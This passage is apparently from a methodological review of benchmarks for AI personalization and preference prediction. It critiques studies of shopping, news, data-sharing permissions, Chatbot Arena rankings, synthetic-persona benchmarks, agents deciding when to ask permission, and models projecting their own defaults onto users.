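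Matrix factorization was right 38.86% of the time when the player had a history in the same story, and 29.09% when the history came only from other stories. Xu and colleagues think this is because preferences depend on the setting, so someone who likes action in a science-fiction story may not want it in a mystery.

That may be true, but the method would have trouble with new stories even if tastes carried over perfectly, because it connects options through the people who chose them. The average player tried only 1.4 stories, and just 195 people played all six. The method therefore had few players who could link choices across stories, such as drawing a sword in one and chasing the suspect in another.

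The two percentages also come from different test cases, 7,310 with history from the same story and 983 with history from other stories. A player with no history in a story is probably near its beginning, where choices are harder to predict. The popularity baseline was right on 30.5% of opening choices, compared with 42.1% at the deepest level. So the 29.09% may reflect the difficulty of opening choices more than the value of history from other stories. Predicting the same decisions twice, once from each kind of history, would separate these two effects.

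### How wrong options change the score

In the stories, the player saw every option in the test. But a shop sells millions of products, so researchers have to choose a few to compare with the one the customer bought. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the test results depend on which products the researchers choose.

The test used 5,648 shopping sessions from a platform where people watch videos and livestreams and can buy products. In each session, the user searched at least twice, looked at nine or more other products in the same category, and bought something within 30 minutes of the first search. The model received up to 60 records of what the user had viewed, liked or bought before, along with the user's first relevant search, which was often vague, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day). It then ranked the candidate products. The scores below are the share of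 sessions in which it ranked the purchased product first.

| Model | Random products as wrong options | Products the user had viewed |
|---|---|---|
| UniSAR, a recommender trained on shopping data | 81.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.3% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.1% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.9% | 25.6% |

If someone searches for a campus outfit and the options are a shirt, a blender, cat food and a phone charger, any competent model will pick the shirt without knowing anything about the customer. GPT-5.2's 95.9% therefore mostly reflects its ability to match products to a search, rather than knowledge of people's tastes.

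The other column shows a much harder test, with about 14 products per session, where random guessing would score around 7%. Even here, most of the score doesn't come from the user's history. Given the vague search, GPT-5.2 scored 23.8% without the history and 25.6% with it. With the user's last, more specific search instead, it scored 33.4% without the history, and the history added another four points. GPT-5.5, a later model, scored 25.4% with the vague search and the history, no better than GPT-5.2.

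Tests with hard options can also understate how well a model has learned a person's taste. Suppose a customer always buys cheap cotton shirts. The shirts she looks at before buying will mostly be cheap and cotton too, so her taste won't help the model predict which one she buys. Her choice among products she already likes may depend on a discount, a photo or chance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the platform's ranking and the available stock also affect what people buy.

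On a sample of 100 sessions, human judges picked the purchased product from the vague search 34% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-5.2. With the specific search, the judges were right 40% of the time and GPT-5.2 38%. The judges' scores suggest that the available evidence often doesn't determine the choice, though they aren't an upper limit on accuracy, because the judges didn't know the customers.

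An intermediate test could take its wrong options from products that other people looked at after the same search. Matching the search would no longer be enough to identify the customer's choice, and the wrong options wouldn't be limited to products that already suited the customer's taste.

### Swapping one user's history for another's

Yang and colleagues also ran a wrong-user control. For 500 sessions, they kept the search and the products the same but replaced the customer's history with another person's history of the same length. The model had to pick which of two products the customer had bought, so guessing would score 50%.

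| History the model received | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's own | 83.1% | 79.3% | 79.5% |
| Another user's | 68.1% | 67.7% | 68.5% |
| None | 70.8% | 68.3% | 69.1% |

The swap tested whether the models relied mainly on memorized links between searches and products. If they had, it would have made little difference, so the results are good evidence that they didn't. The results are weaker evidence that the models learned what is distinctive about each customer. Someone searching for a moisturizer has probably looked at skin care before, whereas the other user may have been buying toys. Another skin-care shopper's history might have helped nearly as much as the customer's own.

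Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, tested this problem directly. In their main task, a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, sorted news articles into 15 categories, such as politics or sport, using six earlier articles from the same user's history. This is closer to labelling than to choosing, but the control works the same way. They trained additional components to turn the history into a form the model could use. The test had 1,605 articles from 323 users.

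The researchers replaced a user's history with that of a random user or of a user with similar articles. They also built artificial histories from several other users' articles, chosen to resemble the user's own and, in one version, to have the same categories.

| History | Accuracy | Points below own history |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | 79.4% | – |
| Artificial, with the same categories | 78.4% | 0.9 |
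| Artificial, with similar text | 78.2% | 1.2 |
| None, in a model trained without history | 77.1% | 2.3 |
| Similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| None, in a model trained with history | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| Random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |

The model did 10.1 points better with the user's own history than with a random user's history. Compared with a model that had never had any history, the right history helped by only 2.3 points, while the random one hurt by about 7.9 (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). A researcher who ran only the usual control, a random user's history, would therefore credit all 10.1 points to the user's own history.

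Hiding the history from a model that had learned to rely on it also exaggerates the benefit, at 4.8 points, because that model does worse without the history than one that never relied on it.

To see how much of the gap came from topics, Romanova and colleagues removed the articles' text and left only the six category names. Accuracy was 76.7% with the user's own category names and 68.0% with a random user's. That difference of 8.7 points is 86% of the gap between the full histories. A list such as "politics, politics, sport" therefore reproduces most of the effect, though topics may not cause exactly 86% of it, because the model had not trained on bare category names.

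The benefit also depended on whether the answer appeared in the history. Showing the user's own history, rather than hiding it, raised accuracy by 9.7 points for articles whose category was among the six and lowered it by 0.7 points for the others.

Topics are part of what makes a user's history personal. Knowing that someone always deals with politics is useful, and matching histories by topic removes that information from the comparison. But if a similar person's history works nearly as well as the user's own, the model has learned what type of user this is, and it will tend to be wrong where the user differs from others of that type.

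### Users the model has already seen

The same 323 users also appeared in the training data, but with different articles. To find out whether this overlap mattered, Romanova and colleagues trained new models on half of the users and tested them on both halves.

| Own history compared with | Users seen in training | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Random user's history | 11.0 points better | 7.9 points better |
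| Similar user's history | 3.2 points better | 0.65 points better |
| Artificial history with the same categories | 0.1 points worse | 0.4 points worse |

For unseen users, the advantage over a similar user's history could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval (−1.1 to 2.2 points) includes zero. The ordinary swap still shows a large gap for these users, so it can suggest strong personalization where the stricter comparisons find almost none.

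One possible explanation is that the model used a familiar history to recognize the user, then relied on what it had learned about that user's articles in training. Another experiment fits this explanation. The researchers paired each user with a fixed similar user and trained the model on the partner's history instead. The model scored 78.9%, nearly as much as when trained on users' own histories. When the researchers gave this partner-trained model the users' own histories, its score fell to 76.1%. The partner's history may have served to identify the user, although the model may also just have adapted to the kind of articles the partners had.

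It is uncertain how far these results extend to other tasks. In a small trial on tagging films, the model scored 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with the history hidden. Any history seemed to help, perhaps because it showed the model what the answers should look like. On four further tasks, including predicting product ratings, the researchers found no clear difference between using the user's own history and a random user's.

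### Controls for the next test

Romanova and colleagues consider two checks essential before anyone treats the loss from a swap as evidence of personal knowledge:

- **Unseen users.** Test the model on people who were not in its training data.
- **A model trained without history.** Compare the personalized model with one that has learned to do the task without any.

They recommend three more to narrow down the explanation:

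- **Closer and closer replacements.** Swap in a random user's history, then a similar user's, then an artificial one with matching topics, and report how much of the gap remains each time.
- **Valid answers.** Check how often the model gives an answer in the required format. A strange history can make it produce unusable answers, which look like a loss of personal knowledge. In one of their own comparisons, a careless way of reading the answers lowered one method's accuracy by 4.5 points.
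- **A benchmark for differences between users.** With only about five test articles per user, a tenth of the users seemed to account for half of the effect. Randomized data with the same average effect for everyone looked almost equally uneven, so this was not evidence that personalization helps only a few people.

Some of these checks matter less for a model such as GPT-5.2, which receives the history in its prompt and was presumably not trained on these users. It also often works without a history, so a prompt that leaves it out is a reasonable baseline. In the shopping test, GPT-5.2 gained 12.3 points over that baseline on pairs of products, so its advantage over the swapped history came mostly from the right history helping rather than the wrong one hurting. Yang and colleagues matched the swapped histories on length but don't describe matching them on topic. Repeating the test with another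 skin-care shopper's history would show how much of the 12.3 points is specific to the customer.

### Predicting which data people would share

An assistant that books a flight may need its user's passport number, and asking for permission every time would defeat the purpose of having one. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could learn to give these permissions on the user's behalf. The histories it used are more artificial than purchase records because they consist of decisions about an imagined assistant.

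The researchers recruited 205 Americans online and showed them requests from areas such as travel, finance and health. For each piece of data, participants could choose to always share it, never share it, or answer yes or no for that occasion and be asked again next time. The prediction test used 7,563 decisions from 181 people.

OpenAI's o3-mini received each participant's age range, sex, education, experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, along with their decisions on other requests. It also received predictions from a method that, much like matrix factorization, looks for participants with similar decisions.

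| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| o3-mini without past decisions | 66.9% |
| Always "share" | 69.3% |
| o3-mini with past decisions on 1–4 requests | 77.7% |
| Similar participants only | 83.3% |
| o3-mini with all available past decisions | 84.4% |
| o3-mini and similar participants combined | 85.1% |

The "always share" row is based on Wu and colleagues' counts, in which 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions were to share. The model did worse using what people said about themselves than the "always share" rule did, so that information helped very little. People's past decisions helped much more. The published error rates imply a kappa of about 0.67 for the combined predictor, which is good for this kind of task.

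Part of the gain may come from learning how willing each person is to share data in general, which Cronbach called differential elevation. For entertainment and smart-home requests, about 85% of participants gave the same answer every time, so a rule that repeats a person's usual answer would do well there. Comparing the model with that rule would show how well the model predicts which data a person minds sharing.

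The predictor was weakest where people disagreed. It was always right about hobbies and fitness goals, but right only 59.1% of the time about payment details. It also did badly for people whose answers varied between areas of life. One participant was willing to share travel and health data but not financial or social data, and the predictor was right about that person only 49% of the time.

When the model was most confident, its accuracy was 94.4%, but this covered only 25.9% of the decisions. An assistant could decide those cases itself and ask the user about the rest. Whether this is safe depends on the kind of mistake it makes, because a user can't take back a passport number sent to the wrong company. Across all decisions, the combined predictor shared the data in 15.2% of the cases where the participant would have refused.

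The answer key also leaves out the hardest cases. It counted only "always" and "never" as correct answers, but on average participants gave those answers to fewer than half of the requests (33.8% "always" and 10.7% "never"). For the rest, they wanted the assistant to ask again. The 85.1% therefore applies only to decisions that people were willing to settle in advance, and the test doesn't show whether the model could recognize when its user would want to be asked.

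### How far individuals differ from the average

A user's history can improve on the majority answer only if users want different things. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tried to measure how far individuals depart from the average on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two language models and vote for the better answer. The site combines the votes into a public ranking of the models. The researchers made a separate ranking for each of the 115 users in their data who had voted at least 25 times, and correlated it with the overall one.

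They used two methods. Elo, which comes from chess, starts every model at the same rating and moves the ratings a little after each vote. Bradley–Terry gives each model a strength β, and looks for the strengths that make all the votes together most likely:

probability that A beats B = β_A ÷ (β_A + β_B)

The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.43 with Elo but close to zero (0.04) with Bradley–Terry. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the public ranking is misleading for most users.

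But the difference between 0.43 and 0.04 probably comes from having so few votes. It can't come from the users' tastes, because both methods used the same votes. The users asked 59 questions on average, and the rankings covered 20 models, so each model took part in about six of a typical user's comparisons. Bradley–Terry can give extreme strengths on so little data, because a model that won its only comparison looks unbeatable. Elo changes the ratings only slightly after each comparison.

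A win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. As a rough estimate, if all users had exactly the same preferences and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, one user's win rates would correlate with the true ones at only 15 ÷ √(15² + 20²), or 0.6. The correlation of 0.43 from Elo is lower, so users may well differ, but by much less than 0.43 alone would suggest.

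Noise in each user's ranking lowers the average correlation no matter how many users there are, so the narrow confidence interval that Gârbacea and colleagues calculate around that average doesn't solve the problem. A better check would be to split each user's votes in half, rank the models from each half, and see how well the two rankings agree. If a user's two rankings agree no better with each other than with the public ranking, there is no sign of a personal preference to predict.

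The researchers also predicted users' ratings of the models from the topics and writing style of their questions. Compared with predicting the average rating for every user, this reduced the average error by 35% for Elo ratings and 12% for Bradley–Terry ratings. This is some evidence of stable differences between users, but the test had only 18 users. The researchers also chose their prediction models' settings based on performance on those same 18 users, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

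Even a reliable improvement in prediction might reflect what people ask about rather than what they like. A programmer and a novelist could agree about which model writes better code and which writes better stories, yet rank the models differently because one mostly asks for code and the other for stories. To find out whether their tastes differ, researchers would need both to vote on the same pairs of answers.

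## Benchmarks whose correct answers were not chosen by users

Real users leave incomplete evidence of their tastes, since someone who buys a shirt, for example, rarely explains why. Many researchers who test assistants therefore invent the user. They write a person's tastes, usually with a language model's help, include them in a history of past conversations, and test whether an assistant applies them to a new request. As with the synthetic patients in the medical studies, no real person makes the choice that counts as correct.

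### Making and scoring one item

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice that the same person wants different things in different contexts. In its example, a researcher wants help with papers written with two collaborators. The paper with Dr. Chen, who has disagreed with the researcher before, should focus on classical methods, while the one with Dr. Park should embrace computational methods.

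An item comes about in four steps:

1. A model, mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, expands a short description into a detailed persona. It then writes eight people, places, objects or activities that matter in the persona's life, with a preference attached to each.
2. The model plans a series of sessions in which the persona asks an assistant for help. Each opening request names one of the eight, such as Dr. Chen.
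3. One model plays the user and another plays the assistant. The simulated user rates each reply from 1 to 10 against the hidden preference and hints at what is wrong, until a reply earns a 10.
4. The researchers combine eight past sessions with a new request that involves, say, Dr. Chen again. At least one of the past sessions reveals the preference that applies.

The benchmark has 756 items, three for each of 252 personas. In one of the three, the persona wants the opposite in a different context, and in a second, the persona used to want the opposite. Human annotators checked that the past sessions revealed the preference and that the new request didn't. The researchers revised about 9% of the items by hand.

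The tested model reads the sessions and the new request, then describes the preference it thinks applies. GPT-4o splits both the planted preference and the model's guess into short checklists. Each entry gets 1 point if the other description covers it fully, 0.5 if it covers it partly, and 0 otherwise:

precision = points for the guess's entries ÷ number of entries in the guess

recall = points for the planted entries ÷ number of planted entries

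F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the planted preferences for Dr. Chen are to use classical methods, justify each one, and keep the tone diplomatic. A model guesses four preferences: use classical methods, explain them briefly, write short sentences, and add a summary. If the first guess matches fully and the second gets half credit for a partial match, precision is 1.5 ÷ 4, or 0.375, recall is 1.5 ÷ 3, or 0.5, and the F1 score is 0.43.

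Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the ten models, with an F1 of 55.8 out of 100. It scored 76.3 when it received only the sessions that shared the current preference, so finding those sessions was much of the difficulty. Following a preference was much easier. When the researchers stated it outright, GPT-4o rated the replies of nine of the ten models above 8.6 out of 10.

Most models did better when the persona's preference had changed over time than when it differed between contexts. Kim and colleagues think this is because models rely on the latest sessions, where the current preference tends to appear after a change. A rule that copies the preference from the last session would therefore be a useful baseline. All ten models are from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

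### Remembering a preference and applying it

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simpler benchmark called PrefEval. In one example, a user says they don't like jazz and later asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans. The researchers wrote 1,000 pairs of preferences and requests with help from GPT-4 and two Claude models, and designed each request so that a standard answer would probably go against the preference. Each preference comes in three forms: the user states it, reveals it by accepting or rejecting options, or mentions it in passing in a longer conversation. Unrelated exchanges from other people's real chats separate the preference from the request.

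Claude 3 Sonnet judged whether each answer respected the preference and was helpful. The researchers checked 200 of its judgments by hand and found 5% of them wrong. These are the scores for restaurant recommendations on a trip, with and without a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's earlier preference:

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
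| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

Comparing scores with and without the reminder helps to show whether a model has lost track of the preference or is failing to apply it. After 300 turns, o1-preview could still find the preference but usually didn't use it unless reminded. The reminder didn't help the other two models at that length, so they had probably lost track of the preference. The models are from 2024, so their scores are little evidence of how current assistants would do, but the comparison would be just as useful with newer ones.

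*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersonaMem, a benchmark built with GPT-4o that has 20 personas whose preferences change as things happen to them. A model reads up to 60 past sessions and picks the best of four replies to a new message. The wrong replies use outdated or irrelevant information. The best models scored about 52%, compared with 25% for guessing. Averaged over 15 models, accuracy was 72% on questions about why a preference had changed, but about 36% on questions that required applying a preference in a new area of life.

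That last type is the closest to predicting a counterfactual preference, and its answer key is the weakest. In one example, a user likes their yoga class because it has a fixed weekly schedule, and later mentions having no time to cook. The reply marked correct suggests scheduled weekly lunchbox deliveries. Many people who enjoy a regular yoga class would dislike a standing lunch order, and there is no real user to ask. Annotators reviewed 90 of the answers and judged 90% to be the best of the options, but they could only judge whether an answer fitted the story.

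PrefEval has a similar problem. Someone who dislikes jazz at home might still want to hear some in New Orleans, since the city is famous for it. PrefEval would count recommending a jazz club there as a violation of their preference.

Failures on these benchmarks are therefore more informative than successes. An assistant that forgets what its user said about jazz will also forget what real users tell it. One that scores 100% has remembered the evidence and applied it as the benchmark's writer intended, but a real person with the same history might choose differently.

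The scores also don't measure how often personal history matters in ordinary use. PrefEval uses requests for which a standard answer would probably be wrong, and PersonaMem excludes questions that the model could answer without any context. This selection prevents the inflated scores that a majority baseline exposes in other tests, but it also removes the cases where the user wants what most people want. An assistant that reads too much into old remarks would do most of its damage in those cases.

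*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of personalizing a model, mostly using GPT-5. It used invented users from *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a successor to PersonaMem, and real people from PRISM, a dataset in which participants chose between chatbot replies. After 20 turns, the methods predicted the invented users' choices 26% to 38% of the time and the real people's choices 47% to 61% of the time. The tasks differ too much to conclude that real people are easier to predict. However, the same three methods ranked highest, in the same order, on both datasets, which is some evidence that invented users can be good enough for comparing methods. The comparison covered only six methods and 50 users per dataset, and the top method was the researchers' own.

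### Users who fit a stereotype

*PersonaTrail* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) uses browsing histories recorded on live websites as evidence, but its 100 users are invented. Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model, wrote profiles with age, gender, occupation and hobbies, and picked websites that each person would naturally visit. It then browsed those sites as the user, repeating a preference over five to eight visits. If the preference was a book genre, for example, the visits ended at different books in that genre. Finally, it wrote requests such as "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy".

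The researchers report confirming that the task requires a model to infer preferences. Even so, a high score would show only that the model can recover a pattern that another model planted. A real reader, for example, might look at five crime novels for her father and want something else for herself.

A model that decides which websites a nurse would visit has to rely on its ideas about nurses. Suppose a model invents 100 retired farmers and makes 90 of them country music fans, when only 50 in 100 real retired farmers are. A predictor with the same stereotype could ignore the user's history, guess country music every time, and score 90% on the invented farmers but 50% on the real ones. Testing a baseline given only demographics would reveal this shortcut. This would be especially useful for PersonaMem, where the tested models are told each user's age, gender, race and occupation.

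*PersonaMem-v2* gives each persona some preferences that fit the stereotype, some that go against it, and some that are neutral. If a model were much more accurate on the first kind than on the second, that would suggest it is guessing from the stereotype. Including all three kinds makes the benchmark a better test of whether a model uses the evidence, but the designers chose the mix, so the overall score doesn't estimate accuracy for real people.

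Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) designed *VIBE-Bench* to separate a user's profile (what past conversations reveal about them) from the preference that matters for a new request. In PrefEval, searching the history for "music" would find the remark about jazz. In VIBE-Bench, the history consists of chats about work and hobbies that hint at the user's personality, while the request describes something upsetting that has happened. The model has to infer a personality trait and give advice that suits it. In a second task, the model judges whether the user's job matches their interests, which isn't a prediction of a choice.

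GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini wrote the 3,504 personas, and the correct type of advice comes from a list that links personality traits to ways of coping with emotions. The researchers based this list on psychological studies, but such studies describe groups. If a trait has a correlation of 0.3 with using a coping strategy, and both follow a bell curve, the share of people high in the trait who are also above average in using the strategy is:

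½ + arcsin(0.3) ÷ π ≈ 60%

An answer key that assigned the strategy to everyone high in the trait would be wrong about four in ten of them, and even the rest might not want a chatbot to recommend it. VIBE-Bench therefore tests whether a model can apply knowledge about types of people, and a perfect score would not show that the model knows what an individual wants.

| Benchmark | Who the users are | Where the correct answer comes from |
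|---|---|---|
| CUPID | 252 personas, written mostly by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Preferences written for the persona |
| PrefEval | No full person, only a preference and a request | Preferences written with GPT-4 and Claude |
| PersonaMem | 20 personas, written by GPT-4o | The persona's invented life story |
| PersonaTrail | 100 personas, written by Qwen3.6-27B | Preferences repeated in the browsing history |
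| VIBE-Bench | 3,504 personas, written by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | Psychological theories |

A model may also do better on users written by a model from its own family, or get higher marks from a judge in that family. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on items written mostly by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Kim and colleagues checked for such an advantage and found no sign of it. Their other scores fit that conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth on its own items, and GPT-4o came sixth with itself as the judge. In PrefEval, a Claude model judged the answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored only 7%. None of this rules out a smaller advantage. To measure one, researchers could have two companies' models each write half of the users and check whether every tested model does relatively better on its own family's half.

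Shen and colleagues used Gemini to judge the output of methods that ran on GPT-5, then repeated the evaluation with Claude. This reduces the risk of favouritism, but models from different companies may share stereotypes, so their agreement isn't evidence that a real user would agree.

### Preferences that form during the conversation

All these benchmarks assume that the user already has the preference when the conversation starts. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that this is often unrealistic. A first-time buyer of hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth (how deep the tread is), so it's no use asking which depth they want. Borrowing from economics, the researchers divide product features into three types:

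- **Search features**, such as price, where a question is enough.
- **Experience features**, where people need to see examples before they know what they like.
- **Credence features**, such as the choice between two technical fabrics, where people need an explanation first.

In one study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They could then state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after getting an explanation. Any written answer counted as a preference, so the study doesn't show whether people would still have these preferences when buying a sweater.

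The researchers then built a benchmark called CoShop, with 100 users each for clothes, films and books. Each user corresponds to a real customer or reviewer, and the correct item is the last one that person bought or rated at least four out of five stars. The correct items therefore come from real behaviour, but OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b plays the user. At first, the simulated user has only a few features of the correct item. It gets others when the agent asks, shows examples or explains, depending on the type of feature. After at most five turns, the agent searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the simulated user picks one.

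| Agent | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

No agent exceeded 56% in any category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all the user's preferences at the start, so searching wasn't the main problem. The agents asked many questions but almost never explained anything, so the simulated users never learned about features that needed an explanation. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to ask users to confirm something they had already said. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions of items with complete ones, its average rose from 36% to 46%.

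Some of the failures may come from the simulation. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b to identify which features an agent's message referred to, and it was correct for only 74% of questions. They also inferred from people's past purchases and ratings which features each user could discuss without help. As a result, every simulated reader needs an explanation before having a preference about a book's author, even though many real readers start with the author.

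A more basic problem is that CoShop fixes the correct item before the conversation starts. When a simulated user learns about a feature, they always want whatever the correct item has. If it is a waterproof jacket, learning about waterproofing makes them want a waterproof one. A real shopper might hear that waterproof jackets are less breathable and decide against them. CoShop users gradually uncover a hidden preference instead of forming a new one, which would be harder to score.

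The original customer also made the purchase without this conversation. If a good explanation would have led them to a jacket they liked better, CoShop would mark the agent wrong for recommending it. Two agents that show the same shopper different examples may also leave the shopper with different but sincere preferences, and then no answer written beforehand can be right for both conversations. The care-planning prototype had the same problem, because its users revised some of their preferences while training it.

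Researchers could instead randomly assign real shoppers to different agents and see whether their choices differ. They could then show everyone the same neutral comparison of the alternatives and record who changes their mind, or track who returns their purchase. This could distinguish an agent that helped people work out what they wanted from one that steered them, though it wouldn't give a single accuracy score.

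### When an assistant should check with its user

An assistant can ask when it is unsure what its user wants, and *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether ten models do so at the right times. In one scenario, a user says, "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder," and the proposed action is to move a thumbnail image to the Trash. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for missing information, or refuse. In a second version, the action is to delete the thumbnail permanently. The benchmark has 156 scenarios, including 48 such pairs. The two versions in a pair differ in whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the user can undo it, or who will see the result.

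Three computer science students supplied the answer key. At least two agreed on 149 scenarios, but 70 of those were split two to one. The scenarios don't describe a particular user's habits or past decisions, so the students had to judge what an assistant should do for people in general. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with one student on 77.9% of the scenarios and with another on 52.7%. If the students differ because they would want different things from their own assistants, the majority answer is wrong for whoever is outvoted. They might also differ because they were careless or found a scenario unclear, and asking them the same questions again later would help distinguish these explanations.

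Pochampally also wrote a simple keyword rule after seeing the benchmark. Its answer is to ask for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases, to ask for permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the user's instruction, and otherwise to act. The rule agreed with the students' majority on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models. Always asking for permission would score 47.7%. But the rule's answer changed in only nine of the 48 matched pairs, compared with 22 to 34 for the models. Comparing the rule with the models isn't fair, since Pochampally tailored it to the benchmark, but its results show that a high score is possible without responding to most of the differences that the pairs were meant to test.

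A model that changes its decision more often isn't necessarily better, though, because the students' votes moved in the expected direction in only 20 of the 48 pairs. The largest disagreement was over actions the user hadn't requested. For example, a user asks the assistant to review tomorrow's calendar and report any conflicts, and the proposed action is to move a meeting. Every model became much less willing to act in cases like this, but most students still said to go ahead in eight of the 12.

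A model that always asks first in those eight scenarios loses 5.4 percentage points of agreement (8 ÷ 149). The keyword rule's decision changed in only three of these 12 pairs, so the rule probably lost less. Part of the rule's lead over the models may therefore come from the students' tolerance of unrequested actions, which many users might not share.

Another problem is that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility changed something else too, such as whether the task could succeed. Across all the pairs, raising the stakes reduced the likelihood of acting by 41.7 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 65 points for Claude Opus 4.8. With those 13 pairs excluded, the reductions were 12 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100 points for Claude Opus 4.8.

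The format of the question also affects a model's answers. Pochampally gave ten models the same 48 scenarios in five formats, including one with the options in a different order and one phrased as a policy. How often a model chose to act changed between formats by at most 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, the smallest change of the ten, and by as much as 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model with the largest. The median of these maximum changes was about 17 points, as large as many of the differences between models.

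In another test, the models had to carry out the tasks with simulated tools instead of judging a proposed action. All ten asked for permission less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed with the students most, went from asking in 47.5% of cases to 4.2%, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol only went from 19.2% to 15.8%. The cause is unclear because, with tools, the models also saw no proposed action or mention of permission and answered in a different format. A shift to milder actions that needed no permission probably explains little of the drop, since two reviewers judged that about 95% of calls to the expected tool did what the proposed action would have done.

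The three models that Pochampally tested followed explicit rules about what needs permission at least 97% of the time. Users who write such rules can therefore expect current models to follow them, at least in simple cases. Without such rules, the assistant has to guess what a user would want it to ask about, and researchers can't use the students' labels to check those guesses. They would need users' own decisions, like those in the data-sharing study, where participants decided for themselves what an assistant could share. Researchers could give a model some of a person's decisions about such scenarios and test it on the rest, including cases where the person wants to be asked.

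## Whether models give their own preferences as the user's

People who predict what a relative or spouse would choose often fall back on what they would want themselves, and a language model might do something similar when it has little information about its user. A model that would book a refundable ticket by default may keep predicting refundable tickets even for a traveller who has turned them down for years.

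This comparison requires only the model's default answer, the one it gives without any information about the user, so there is no need to assume that a language model has preferences in the way people do. A model projects if its predictions are biased toward its default even for users whose history points to a different choice.

### How to test for projection

Suppose a hotel offers a cheap room, a room with a harbour view and a room with access to a club lounge. A model given no information about the guest books the club room, while a survey shows that most guests would take the harbour view. A researcher then gives the model the past bookings of 100 guests who chose the cheap room and has it predict each guest's choice. It gets 60 right. If 30 of the 40 wrong predictions are the club room, the model seems to be projecting its own preference onto the guests. If 30 are the harbour view, it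 is probably relying on what most people want.

The guests' bookings might also explain the errors, for instance if many of these guests had once paid for a lounge. Testing a second model with a different default would help rule this out. If it is given the same bookings but its errors lean towards its own default, the bookings can't be the reason.

Many benchmarks offer only two options, so every wrong prediction for someone who disagrees with the model's default answer is that default. To tell whether a model is projecting its default onto users or relying on the majority answer, researchers need questions on which the two differ. If the default is A but 70% of people choose B, a model that projects will have a higher error rate for people who choose B, while one that relies on the majority answer will have a higher error rate for people who choose A.

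Researchers can also use the regression that separates knowledge, projection and stereotype in people, replacing the predictor's own answer with the model's default answer. The default is easy to measure because a model can answer the same question many times with no user described in the prompt. But it is the same for every user, so researchers need many questions or several models to distinguish its effect from that of the average human answer.

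*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used probes, simple statistical models that predict a language model's preferences from its internal activity while it plays a character. A probe's predictions for one character can seem to lean towards the preferences of the model's usual assistant character just because those preferences are near the middle of the group. To check for this, the researchers also measured how much the predictions leaned towards each of the other characters, and found that they leaned no more towards the assistant than towards the others.

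### Donation advice

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives good evidence that models have stable default preferences. It tested five leading models from two companies on 72 possible recipients of a donation. For every pair of recipients, each model chose between them by which had the more positive impact on the world. The ranking from these choices correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with the model's ranking of 36 recipients in a single answer.

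In separate conversations, a simulated user had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two recipients to donate it to. The models' advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with their own rankings. When a user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlation between advice and rankings was 0.80 to 0.91. Without the prompting techniques that discouraged refusals, all five models refused more often to choose between two recipients when the pair included recipients they had ranked low.

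These correlations are very high, but the questions were nearly the same. A model that rates one charity as better for the world can reasonably recommend it to a user who gives no other criterion. The user with $100,000 even asked for more of the money to go to the more useful recipients.

The institute's summary by Slama and colleagues describes simulated users whose priorities matched or opposed the models' preferences. The users in the donation prompts state no priorities. Users state them only in another part of the study, where a user needs help to win prize money for a particular recipient. The models' rankings of the recipients made little difference in that part. On yes-or-no questions about a text, two models were slightly more accurate, by less than one percentage point, when the money would go to a recipient they had ranked high. One model was less accurate in that case, and two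 showed no clear effect. On harder tasks that required tools, none of the five did significantly better for the recipients it had ranked high.

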